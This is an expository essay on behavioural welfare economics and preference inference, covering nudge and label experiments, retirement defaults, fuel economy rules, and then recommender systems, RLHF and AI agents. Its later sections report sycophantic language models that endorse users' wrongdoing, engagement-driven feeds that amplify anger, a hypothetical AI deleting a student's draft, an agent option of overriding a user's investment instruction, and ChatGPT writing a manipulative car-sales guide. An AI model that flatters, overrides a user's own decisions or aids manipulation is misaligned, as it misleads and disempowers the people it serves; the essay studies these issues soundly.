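Allcott and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whose choices real labels change. In the first, 1,267 American car owners considered leasing a sedan that does 23 miles to the gallon or one that does 30. They said what they would pay for each car if fuel were free. The experimenters subtracted the cost of fuel, using each person's mileage and local fuel price, and treated the result as the car's true value to that person. Participants then chose between the cars at a series of prices, with fuel no longer free, and earned more when their choices matched those values.

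On average, they overvalued the less fuel-efficient car by $135 a year. The difference in fuel costs was about $304 a year, so they ignored roughly 44 percent of it, a larger share than studies of actual car sales suggest. The extra fuel also caused $50 a year in climate damage.

This benchmark is unusually clear, because the payment rule determined which answers were best. But it depends on people's first answers, about a world of free fuel, being sound. The individual estimates of bias had a standard deviation of $735, which suggests that many answers were careless. Allcott and colleagues allow for this noise statistically, though their method requires strong assumptions about how the noise is distributed.

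In the second experiment, 2,619 people recruited through Facebook chose between 12-packs of their favourite sugary drinks and sugar-free alternatives. About a fifth received a pack they had chosen. Their average bias, estimated with the survey formula, was $2.56 a pack, and health costs to others added $1.22.

Participants in both experiments then chose again. Most saw labels on the screen, but a control group did not. The car labels included the official ones for mileage and fuel cost, and the drink labels ranged from enlarged nutrition facts to graphic warnings.

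| | Fuel economy labels, per car per year | Drink labels, per 12-pack |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias plus cost to others | $185 | $3.78 |
| Average effect on valuation | −$59 | −$0.43 |
| Standard deviation of the effect | $174 | $0.86 |

The labels moved purchases in the intended direction, but their effects varied widely. With no tax in place, the welfare gain from a label is approximately

½s × {ρ[m² − (m + a)²] − 2c − v}.

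Here m is the average distortion from bias and costs to others, and a is the label's average effect, which is negative. The variance of the effect is v, and the effect's covariance with the distortion is c, which is negative if the label most discourages the people who overbuy most. The number s measures how strongly purchases respond to price, and ρ is the share of a tax that is added to the buyer's price.

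The fuel labels' average effect produces a gain of $4.36 per car per year, but the unevenness of their effects produces a loss of $4.43, for a net loss of 7 cents. If the government has already set the best tax, the gain disappears and the loss is the full $4.43. Applying the formula to the drink figures gives a gain of about 10 cents a pack without a tax and a loss of about 7 cents with the best tax.

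The drink labels also did more to discourage people with less bias. The graphic warnings had almost three times as much effect on other people as on those who said they "definitely" drank too much. They lowered demand more than the nutrition labels did but were worse for welfare. Participants said they would pay about $1 to avoid a pack with the graphic warning and about $2 to get one with the nutrition label, and counting these amounts would widen the welfare gap.

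The experiments show that a fall in sales is poor evidence of a gain in welfare, but they do not prove that labels do harm. The losses are tiny compared with a $5,600 annual lease, and modest changes in the assumptions could turn some of them into gains. People may also choose differently on a screen than in a showroom.

### Nudges as price changes

Chetty and his co-authors' calculation for one shop also works for whole markets. *The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026), a Becker Friedman Institute working paper, collects 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and prices. For each market, it divides the average effect of nudges by the average response to price. The result is the tax or subsidy that would change behaviour as much as the average nudge does.

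| Market | Average effect of a nudge | Equivalent price change | Yearly gain from the nudge | Yearly gain from the best tax or subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4.75% less use | 10.7% tax | $104 | $744 |
| Cigarettes | About 14% less demand | 28.1% tax | $104 | $69 |
| Flu vaccine | 34.8% more vaccinations | 104.2% subsidy | $28 | $61 |
| Water | 6.5% less use | 17.3% tax | $23 | $26 |
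| Alcohol | 19.1% less drinking | 34.2% tax | $196 | $278 |

(The gains are per household for electricity and water, and per smoker, person or drinker for the rest. They assume no existing taxes or subsidies.)

The equivalent price changes are useful because they show that even a 5 percent fall in electricity use would take a sizeable tax to achieve. They don't depend on any view about welfare, but the welfare gains do, because List and colleagues assume in their main analysis that a nudge removes the whole bias and has no other effect. On that assumption, people's choices after the nudge show what they really want, and the equivalent price change measures their mistake in terms of price.

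The assumption explains why nudges sometimes work better than taxes. A perfect nudge leaves only the cost to others, e, uncorrected, which causes a loss of e²/2 per buyer in the simple model above. The best tax covers that cost but corrects only the average bias, so the remaining loss is half the variance of the bias. The nudge is therefore better when the standard deviation of the bias is larger than e. List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2023) derived essentially the same condition in *Judging Nudging*, an earlier study of three of these markets.

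The estimated bias depends heavily on how much of it the nudges are assumed to remove. The cigarette nudges are equivalent to a tax of about $2.25 a pack, so if they remove the whole bias, the bias is $2.25. As a check, List and colleagues also assume that health nudges remove only 17 percent of it. The estimate then rises to about $13 a pack, and the tax does better than the nudge for cigarettes too. The 17 percent comes from the drink labels, which offset $0.43 of a $2.56 bias, and there is no particular reason to expect cigarette warnings to work equally well.

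Even this check assumes that a nudge shrinks everyone's bias by the same proportion. The model therefore excludes warnings that mostly affect people who were already careful, although the drink experiment found something close to this. The gains from nudges in the table are probably too high wherever nudges reach the wrong people. The finding that taxes usually do more good in total is more reliable, since badly aimed nudges would strengthen it.

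The value of a nudge also depends on existing taxes. The average American cigarette tax is $3.01 a pack, and List and colleagues put the optimal tax at $3.00 under their main assumptions, so adding a nudge would reduce smoking below the level they consider optimal.

### Choosing a retirement default

Putting a dollar value on a bias is harder when people do nothing. Many American workers stay at the contribution rate their employer's 401(k) pension plan sets by default. In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (2015), Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov compare several explanations. Changing the rate may take real effort, workers may put it off or not think about it, or the default may anchor their idea of a sensible rate.

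An example shows why the explanation matters. Suppose three workers would ideally save 3, 6 and 9 percent of their pay, and each loses $100 for every percentage point away from the ideal. Each fills in the form to change the rate only if keeping the current rate would cost more than $500. Filling in the form may really be as bad for them as losing $500, or it may take only $50 worth of effort and they keep putting it off.

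| Default rate | Who changes it | Total loss if the form really costs $500 | Total loss if it really costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Nobody | $600 | $600 |
| 0% | The workers who want 6% and 9% | $1,300 | $400 |
| 20% | Everybody | $1,500 | $150 |

The workers behave identically in both columns, so the employer can't tell from data on who opts out which column applies. If the form is a real burden, the employer should choose the default that the fewest people opt out of, as Sunstein and Thaler suggested. But if the workers are procrastinating, the employer does best with an absurd default that makes everyone fill in the form.

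Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov find that the best default depends on why workers stay with the default, on which choices count as a guide to welfare, and on features of the plan such as penalties for workers who make no active choice. But the range of possible welfare effects in their study was often narrow, so an employer may be able to rule out bad defaults without knowing exactly why workers stay with them.

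The stakes may also be smaller than early studies implied. Automatic enrolment sharply raises participation among new employees, but many of them soon change jobs. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), James Choi and four co-authors followed nine 401(k) plans, allowing for employees who leave before they are entitled to the employer's full contribution or who withdraw their savings when they leave. They found that, in the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6 percent of income, or $300 a year for someone earning $50,000. Automatically raising the default contribution rate each year added only another 0.3 percent, because many workers declined the increases.

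That figure will disappoint anyone who hoped defaults would solve the problem of retirement saving. But the workers who withdrew their money didn't necessarily make a mistake. Some were probably between jobs and needed it, and for them an account they could empty may have been worth having.

### Fuel savings that buyers seem to ignore

American fuel economy standards require carmakers to meet an average mileage target across the cars they sell, which pushes buyers towards more fuel-efficient cars than they would otherwise choose. If regulators count the fuel savings as a benefit to those buyers, they imply that the buyers were neglecting these savings.

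In September 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) loosened fuel economy standards. In *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), NHTSA blames earlier rules for cars that match neither market demand nor families' needs. Regulators had projected that model year 2031 cars would average 50.4 miles per gallon. They now expect 34.9, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026).

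NHTSA set out the economic argument most fully in *PRIA Appendix 2* (2025), an alternative analysis that accompanied the proposed rule. The appendix argues that if two cars cost the same and a buyer chooses the one that uses more fuel, the buyer must value its other features, such as space or towing power, more than the extra fuel. A rule that makes the buyer switch therefore does harm, however much fuel it saves. The appendix estimates this harm from the prices carmakers paid one another for compliance credits. Credits became much more expensive as standards tightened, which NHTSA takes as evidence that buyers resist more fuel-efficient cars. In its model, relaxing the standard lowers the average fuel economy achieved in 2031 by 7.5 miles per gallon and saves buyers about $220 per car for each mile per gallon. The total is $1,651 a car, or about $21 billion for 13 million cars.

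NHTSA is right that nobody should count the fuel savings without also counting the features that buyers give up. But credit prices show only that buyers resist, and a buyer who overlooks fuel costs can make the same choice at the same price as one who needs to tow a boat. Suppose two cars sell for the same price, but one uses $3,000 more fuel over its life. A fully attentive buyer would choose the less efficient car only if its other features were worth at least $3,000 to that person. A buyer who ignores 44 percent of fuel costs, as in the label experiment, would choose it even if those features were worth only $1,680. If they are actually worth $2,000 to this buyer, the purchase is a $1,000 mistake.

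The appendix rules out the second buyer by assuming that the private benefits of consumer choice are never negative, a restriction that the main analysis of the proposal does not impose. It supports this assumption with evidence that buyers value "a significant portion" of lifetime fuel costs, but such buyers could still ignore a large part of those costs.

Campaigners make the opposite simplification. Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Guts Mile-Per-Gallon Auto Rule* (2026) credits the old standards with $35 billion in savings for consumers but doesn't address what else those consumers wanted from a car. Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026) reports the Transportation Department's headline figure of $1,300 off the average new vehicle. That figure is also incomplete, because a cheaper car can cost more to run.

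*Circular No. A-4* (2023), the White House Office of Management and Budget's instructions to agencies on cost-benefit analysis, listed behavioural biases among the possible reasons to regulate. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke it and restore the 2003 version. That version favours evidence from actual choices and sets a demanding burden of proof for mandatory quality standards where better information would be enough. But it also acknowledges that people can process adequate information badly, so an agency may still count fuel savings if it can show that buyers neglect them.

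NHTSA suggests informing buyers better instead of restricting which cars they can buy. That would allow for the differences between someone who drives 5,000 miles a year and someone who drives 25,000. The labels in the car experiment were also meant to inform buyers better, but on average they offset less than half of the bias. A label that showed drivers their own fuel costs, based on their own mileage, was not detectably more effective than the others.

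## Inferring preferences from biased behaviour: the problem for AI

Companies that build AI systems infer preferences from almost everything their users do, whereas a regulator who taxes soda has to estimate only one mistake about one product. A recommender system, the software that decides which posts or videos a person sees, learns from clicks, likes and viewing time. Language models are trained partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people pick the better of two answers and developers then adjust the model to produce more answers like it. A robot can learn a task from a person's demonstrations. In each case the developer treats behaviour as evidence of what people want, although some of the behaviour may be mistaken.

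Researchers often leave this assumption unexamined. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They trace RLHF to the economic theory of revealed preference. Economists call the difficulty identification, the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that fit equally well. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes it as the defining challenge of econometrics. Engineers more often take the goal as given and ask how to achieve it.

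### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove formally that behaviour alone cannot show what someone wants. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it, and a planner p, which stands for the person's whole way of choosing, biases included. The planner turns the goal into behaviour π:

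p(R) = π.

An observer sees only behaviour, π. The theorem states that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner (a way of choosing) produces that behaviour when given that goal. The proof is simple, because a planner can ignore the goal and produce π regardless. Behaviour therefore constrains only the combination of a goal and a planner.

Suppose a cafeteria customer always takes cake when the choice is cake or fruit. At least three kinds of agent would do this:

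| Agent | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Way of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the dish with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the dish with the lower reward |
| No goal, fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Always takes cake |

A robot waiter choosing on the customer's behalf should bring cake to the first agent and fruit to the second, while the choice makes no difference to the third. If the robot brings cake with probability x, its expected loss is 1 − x with the first agent and x with the second. Whatever x is, one of these losses is at least half a unit, which is half the maximum possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of the same form.

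Watching the customer for longer would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, including any experiment an economist might devise. Even then, a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else makes the person look perfectly rational. Norman, Norma and Felicity agreed that a diner's good depended on one or both of two scores, whereas the theorem allows any goal.

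### Why simpler explanations don't help

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This preference might seem to rule out the habit explanation, because saying that a chess player wants to win and describing how she searches for good moves is much shorter than listing what she would do in every position.

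But the shortest program for her moves will already use that shortcut, and the habit explanation can copy the whole program. Any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour also generates it, since one only has to apply p to R. So

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant.

The habit explanation consists of π and an instruction to ignore the goal, so

K(habit explanation) ≤ K(π) + a small constant.

Together, these mean that no explanation can be much shorter than the habit explanation. The same reasoning applies to the agent that gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does, and to its anti-rational counterpart. More generally, negating both the planner and the goal turns any sensible explanation into its opposite and adds almost nothing to its length. The small difference in length depends on the programming language.

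Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most of us would accept is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would need many such details. This part of the argument is only a conjecture, but the reversal of signs does not depend on it and is enough to show that an observer can't use simplicity to determine whether the customer wants the cake.

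### Assumptions that do help

People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they cannot learn from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

The most obvious assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Hardly anyone would object to it, and it rules out absurd goals such as those of the anti-rational customer, so the theorem is less alarming than it first appears. But the assumption doesn't settle the cases that economists argue about, such as Joe's. A customer who enjoys cake and thinks it worth the calories is fairly rational, and so is one who would rather eat fruit but sometimes gives in.

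Another possibility is to look at how a person decides as well as what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is even better. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. But we would still have to know which part of the procedure represented the cards and which represented his manner, and nobody can read a brain that way.

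### Building in the bias, or learning it

Early attempts to solve the problem put particular biases into the model by hand. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value. In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. With made-up values of 6 for the café and 4 for the doughnut, and k = 1, the calculation might be:

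| Alice's position | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps from the doughnut, four from the café | 4/4 = 1 | 6/5 = 1.2 |
| At the doughnut shop, one step from the café | 4/1 = 4 | 6/2 = 3 |

A biased person may head for the café but end up with a doughnut. Evans and colleagues gave a program that allowed for this bias data on three trips by one person, two ending in doughnuts and one at the café. It put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59. A program that did not allow for the bias inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as random error.

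In a related experiment, people who had seen two earlier visits to the café also favoured temptation as the explanation for a route like Alice's. This shows that the assumption is familiar, but not that the café was better for her, because the program, like the long-run criterion, sets the discount aside.

A wrong guess about a person's bias can be worse than no guess. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who underestimates how long a paper will take, works through the night and misses the deadline. An AI system that attributed this to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

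Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They simulated people with various biases moving around small grids, some of whose squares carried rewards or penalties, and trained a neural network to imitate how they planned. They needed to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the person is close to optimal or that the researcher already knows the goals in some tasks. They then measured how much of the available reward one could collect by pursuing the inferred goals:

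| Assumption about the simulated person | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 67% |
| Plans well, with random errors | 80% |
| Unknown bias, but close to optimal | 86% |
| Unknown bias, with some goals already known | 90% |
| Unknown bias, no further help | 3% |

The last row nearly demonstrates the theorem. When the simulated people planned perfectly, this version predicted their moves in new grids better than any other, with 72 percent correct, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from near-optimal planning. But the preferences it inferred were almost useless as a guide to what those people wanted, so a developer who tested only predictions would have chosen the wrong version.

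The learned planning models also did worse than a hand-written one when the planner was perfect, recovering about 87 percent of the reward instead of 98 percent. These results also came from simulations, in which Shah and colleagues knew the true goals because they had written them. With real people, somebody would have to supply the "known" goals first. More recent researchers have often sought better evidence instead, by asking users what they want or collecting their ratings later.

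### When more use means less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that is meant only to benefit its users but has data only on how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

In the model, each user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. An item, such as a video, is worth v on average to the reflective side and uses time worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side wants another with probability q. The impulsive side moves on to the next item with probability p, whether or not the reflective side has had enough. On average, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items that the reflective side wants, followed by p/(1 − p) that it doesn't. So

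session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away altogether. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the pull of the next item has these effects:

| Pull of the next item, p | Items seen | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

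If a platform kept raising p, sessions would grow longer until p was just past five sixths, when the user would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the longest sessions always leave the user with a benefit of zero. Yet sessions can also grow because the content holds the reflective side's interest for longer. If p stayed at 0 and q rose to about 0.93, the user would again see 14 items, but with a benefit of 7 instead of 1. The platform can't tell from session lengths alone whether p or q has risen.

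A stronger pull isn't always bad either, since people often enjoy things that are hard to put down. If raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raised the average item's value from 1.5 to 1.7, the benefit would rise from 5 to 6.

The model explains how a well-meaning platform could do harm without any pressure from advertisers. But "benefit" here means benefit to the reflective side, whose preferences Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat as the person's "actual" ones. Someone who means to read long essays but watches football clips instead may have been wrong about the plan, like the consultant who stayed at home on Saturday.

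### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how far what people engage with differs from what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set was the first ten tweets in the timeline ranked by Twitter's algorithm, which predicted engagement such as replies and retweets. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

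The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers varied across the chronological tweets.

| Algorithm's choices compared with recent tweets | Difference |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
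| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| User's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |

Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. But among political tweets, the algorithm chose angrier ones that people said they wanted less. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so a company that looked only at usage would have considered it a success.

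Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by what that person said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People apparently want less abuse of their own side. A variation that broke ties against hostile tweets reduced the hostility without showing people more from their own side. That may well be an improvement, but it launders preferences instead of purifying them, because the case for it does not rest on what each user wants.

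The audit covered a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. They may also have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy angry tweets. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of the same site, now called X, in autumn 2024. It measured how closely each person's ranking of broad values, such as tradition or caring for others, matched the values in their feed, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Posts from accounts people followed scored 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted within those posts scored −0.15, with a larger mismatch for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

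Replies may explain part of this. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, but those they replied to matched less well, and for Democrats the match was slightly negative. X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Only 149 participants supplied data on their own engagement, and Epstein and colleagues have not tested the mechanism directly. If this explanation is right, the users need not be biased. Someone may reply to a post in order to disagree with it, and the algorithm then wrongly treats the reply as a request for more.

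### Ratings of flattering answers

Ratings may not work better than clicks, even though a rating is meant as a judgment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that people rate flattery highly. They first tested 11 language models, which endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

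Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a conflict and an AI response to it. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up either to flatter them or not to.

| Effect of the flattering responses | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
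| Rated quality of the responses | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, so training a model on such ratings would teach it to flatter.

It is less clear that the ratings went against participants' own interests. Cheng and colleagues did not ask them weeks later whether they wished they had apologised, and some may have been right not to. The evidence that flattery misled them is mainly other people's verdicts about similar conflicts. Those verdicts give good reason to worry about the friend or relative on the other side, which is a moral reason to discount the ratings.

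*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to showing what users think once the effects appear. It examines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of real conversations with a language model. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was still above average when there were signs that a user's beliefs had actually been distorted, but well below average when there were signs that their value judgments or actions had been.

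These were different conversations, so nobody has shown that the same users changed their minds. The pattern still makes sense, because people who have acted on bad advice may notice the results, while people who have come to believe something false have no reason to complain. Waiting for a later judgment helps only with mistakes that the person eventually discovers.

### Which judgment should count?

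A later judgment deserves more weight when the person has learned something relevant in the meantime. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a laptop will run a certain game. The customer gives the answer a thumbs-up but then finds that the game won't start. The customer's rating a week later is better evidence than the first, for the same reason that Norma's choice between open boxes is better evidence than her choice between closed ones.

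*RLHS* (2025) supports this with a theorem about ratings made with hindsight. As raters see more steps of the outcome, the gap between their comparisons and those of someone who could see all its consequences shrinks exponentially. Ordinary RLHF corresponds to no hindsight. But the theorem again assumes near-rationality, now at the later date when raters judge the outcome. It requires that, apart from random errors, they favour whichever outcome is better for them.

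A judgment doesn't gain such an advantage just by being made later. Someone who spends an evening arguing about politics online and regrets it the next morning may have learned nothing new overnight. They may be attending to different things, like Joe at the mirror. A developer who trains a feed on the answers users give the next morning makes the same choice as an economist who sets β to 1.

Survey answers deserve more weight than behaviour when the behaviour didn't express a choice for the thing, as with an angry reply, but less when people are describing who they would like to be. Careful reflection can expose a factual error or a conflict between someone's aims, but SuperReasoner might still not rank the cake against the fruit after unlimited reflection.

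In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a developer who trusts the later or more reflective judgment attributes it to the goal R and attributes the earlier behaviour to a fault in the planner p. A developer who trusts the behaviour does the reverse. Both accounts can fit everything the person does and says, so the developer is choosing how to purify the preference even if all the data come from the user. The developer also cannot leave conflicting options unranked, as Bernheim and Rangel do, because a feed has to put some post first. The developer could ask users which of their judgments the feed should follow, but their answer may depend on whether they are asked in the evening or the next morning.

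## When an AI system acts on corrected preferences

A feed that misjudges what people want shows them posts they can scroll past. An AI agent, which carries out tasks for its user, can do things that are harder to undo. Suppose Maya, who is 55, has $100,000 of retirement savings in a diversified fund and tells her agent to put all of it into one company's shares. The agent could respond in at least five ways:

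| Response | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Obey | Buys the shares |
| Copy past behaviour | Keeps the money in the fund, because Maya has always chosen funds |
| Inform and ask again | Explains the risk, checks a few facts with her, and buys the shares if she still wants them |
| Steer by default | Puts 10 percent into the shares and leaves the rest in the fund unless she tells it to go further |
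| Override | Refuses, or buys something safer |

Economists and philosophers designed laundering, purification, P* and the opportunity criterion for governments and markets, so applying them to Maya takes some extrapolation. Laundering gives the agent hardly any reason to interfere, since Maya is deciding about her own money. If she picked the company because it refuses to hire immigrants, Harsanyi's filter would discount the pleasure she takes in that but still count her hope of a profit.

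An agent that purifies preferences would try to separate what Maya wants from what she expects. Suppose the fund will turn her savings into either $225,000 or $100,000 by the time she retires, with equal chances, while the shares will be worth $400,000 with probability p and $25,000 otherwise. If she values money by its square root, as Kőszegi and Rabin's Fiona does, then in thousands of dollars

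fund = 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 10 = 12.5,

shares = 20p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 15p,

and the shares are better for her only if p is above 0.5. Maya thinks it is 0.6. An agent that puts it at 0.4 would value the shares at 11 and keep the fund. But nobody knows the true odds for a share, as they do for a coin. The agent also has to infer the square root from her past choices, and the answer depends on it. Even at 0.4, the shares pay more on average ($175,000 against $162,500), so a bolder investor who accepted the agent's odds would still buy them.

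Under Bernheim and Rangel's method, the agent first has to find out whether Maya has misunderstood something, such as confusing the company with another of a similar name. If she has, the agent sets her request aside, and her remaining choices rank the fund above the shares. If she hasn't, her request counts alongside her earlier choices of the fund, and P* ranks neither option above the other. Her years in the fund are weak evidence if it was her employer's default and she never looked at it. The agent will usually have to ask her which case applies, so the method favours informing her and asking again. It gives no guidance if she then repeats the request. An agent that then obeys does so because the money is hers, not because it has found that the shares are better for her.

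Sugden's opportunity criterion rules out overriding Maya, and also copying her past behaviour if that means ignoring what she has just said. It doesn't help the agent choose among the other three responses, because she can get the shares under any of them.

### What instructions and past choices reveal

Obeying people's instructions works well only if they can say what they want, and copying their past choices works well only if those choices show it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches in an online experiment with 267 American adults. Participants chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar pairs. One agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, received only the person's choices, and another received only the instructions. Participants then chose from the new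 pairs themselves, without knowing that Ellis and Huang would use these choices to score the agents.

| What the prediction was based on | Share of the person's new choices predicted |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |
| A standard economic model fitted to those choices | 75% |

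Choices have a real but small advantage over instructions, less than half a question in 13. Few choices are needed, since two well-selected ones predicted as much as the instructions did. Claude's own instructions did better than most people's, which suggests that words can convey preferences but people have difficulty putting theirs into words. Choices worked better for 46 percent of participants and instructions for 28 percent, with the rest tied. When Ellis and Huang asked participants to pick one of the two agents, only 56 percent of those for whom one agent did better picked that agent, which is not significantly better than guessing.

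This scoring treats people's later choices as correct. Some of the questions were of the kind Allais devised, and each conflict in a participant's earlier answers to them lowered the instructed agent's accuracy by 4.1 percentage points and the other agent's by 2.6. But someone who writes down a rule and then breaks it may, like Savage, wish they had kept to it. The scoring would then penalize an agent that follows the rule, even though it did what the person wanted. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when stated and revealed preferences diverge, for example because of present bias, it may be unclear which are the true ones.

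When an agent has both a person's instructions and their history, its developer's training affects which it follows. Where the two pointed to different gambles, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. Two people with the same instructions and history could therefore get different investments by using different agents, and neither would be likely to know why.

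The experiment is less helpful for a request like Maya's because its new gambles closely resembled the old ones, whereas she is asking for something she has never done. An agent that relied on her history would treat every change of mind as an error.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra tested how well people instruct AI agents when the goal is clear. Participants wrote instructions for agents negotiating the price of a used Toyota, one set for the buyer and one for the seller. The seller could sell elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000. Participants were paid more when their agents captured more of the $4,000 difference, and they could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting.

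The agents' results varied at least as much as when people haggled with each other directly, even though everyone wanted the same thing. The personal characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions explained about 17 percent of the variation, although the agents had no information about these characteristics. The content of the instructions explained about 63 percent. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

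The quality of the agent matters too. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded goods on behalf of the company's employees. Practical Ecommerce reports that agents running the larger Opus model earned $2.68 more per sale and paid $2.45 less per purchase than those running the smaller Haiku model.

An instruction is therefore imperfect evidence of what a user wants, even when the user simply wants money. This gives an agent good reason to ask what its user meant, but much less reason to replace the user's goal, since nobody in the car experiment was mistaken about wanting a better price.

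### Choice engines

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) proposes a more active role for AI: a "choice engine" that uses information about a person's situation and preferences to recommend what to choose. His main argument is that people differ, as they did in the experiment on sugary drink labels. For example, people will on average pay to receive reports on their home energy use, but some would pay not to receive them. An engine with enough information about each person could help those who make mistakes and leave the others alone.

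For pensions, Sunstein suggests enrolling each employee in the plan most likely to improve their well-being, given what the employer knows, with a right to opt out. He admits it may be hard to identify the best plan for, say, a cautious 50-year-old with two children and a salary of $150,000, but many plans are clearly unsuitable. Engines could also differ in how paternalistic they are. One might only offer a menu. A moderately paternalistic one might display "are you sure you want to?" or require several clicks to buy a high-fee plan. A highly paternalistic one would forbid the purchase. Maya could encounter any of these when she asks for the shares.

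Some details of the proposal raise older problems again. Sunstein would let users choose between a simple engine and a detailed one, or assign them whichever the AI thinks they would choose if they were informed and unbiased. In the second case, the AI has to purify a preference before it recommends anything. He also suggests that an engine might include the cost of carbon emissions when it ranks cars as good, better and best. That may be good policy, but "best" would no longer mean best for the buyer, so an engine that does this by default should tell the buyer. Sunstein would let buyers see the ranking with and without that cost.

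Sunstein names three risks. An engine might have too little information about people and treat everyone of the same age and income alike. It might have biases of its own, including some that people don't share. And its designers might want to exploit users' mistakes instead of correcting them. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it produced ten techniques, such as showing buyers a luxury model first so that the target car looks cheap. The guide began and ended with remarks about ethics, which a dealer could easily ignore.

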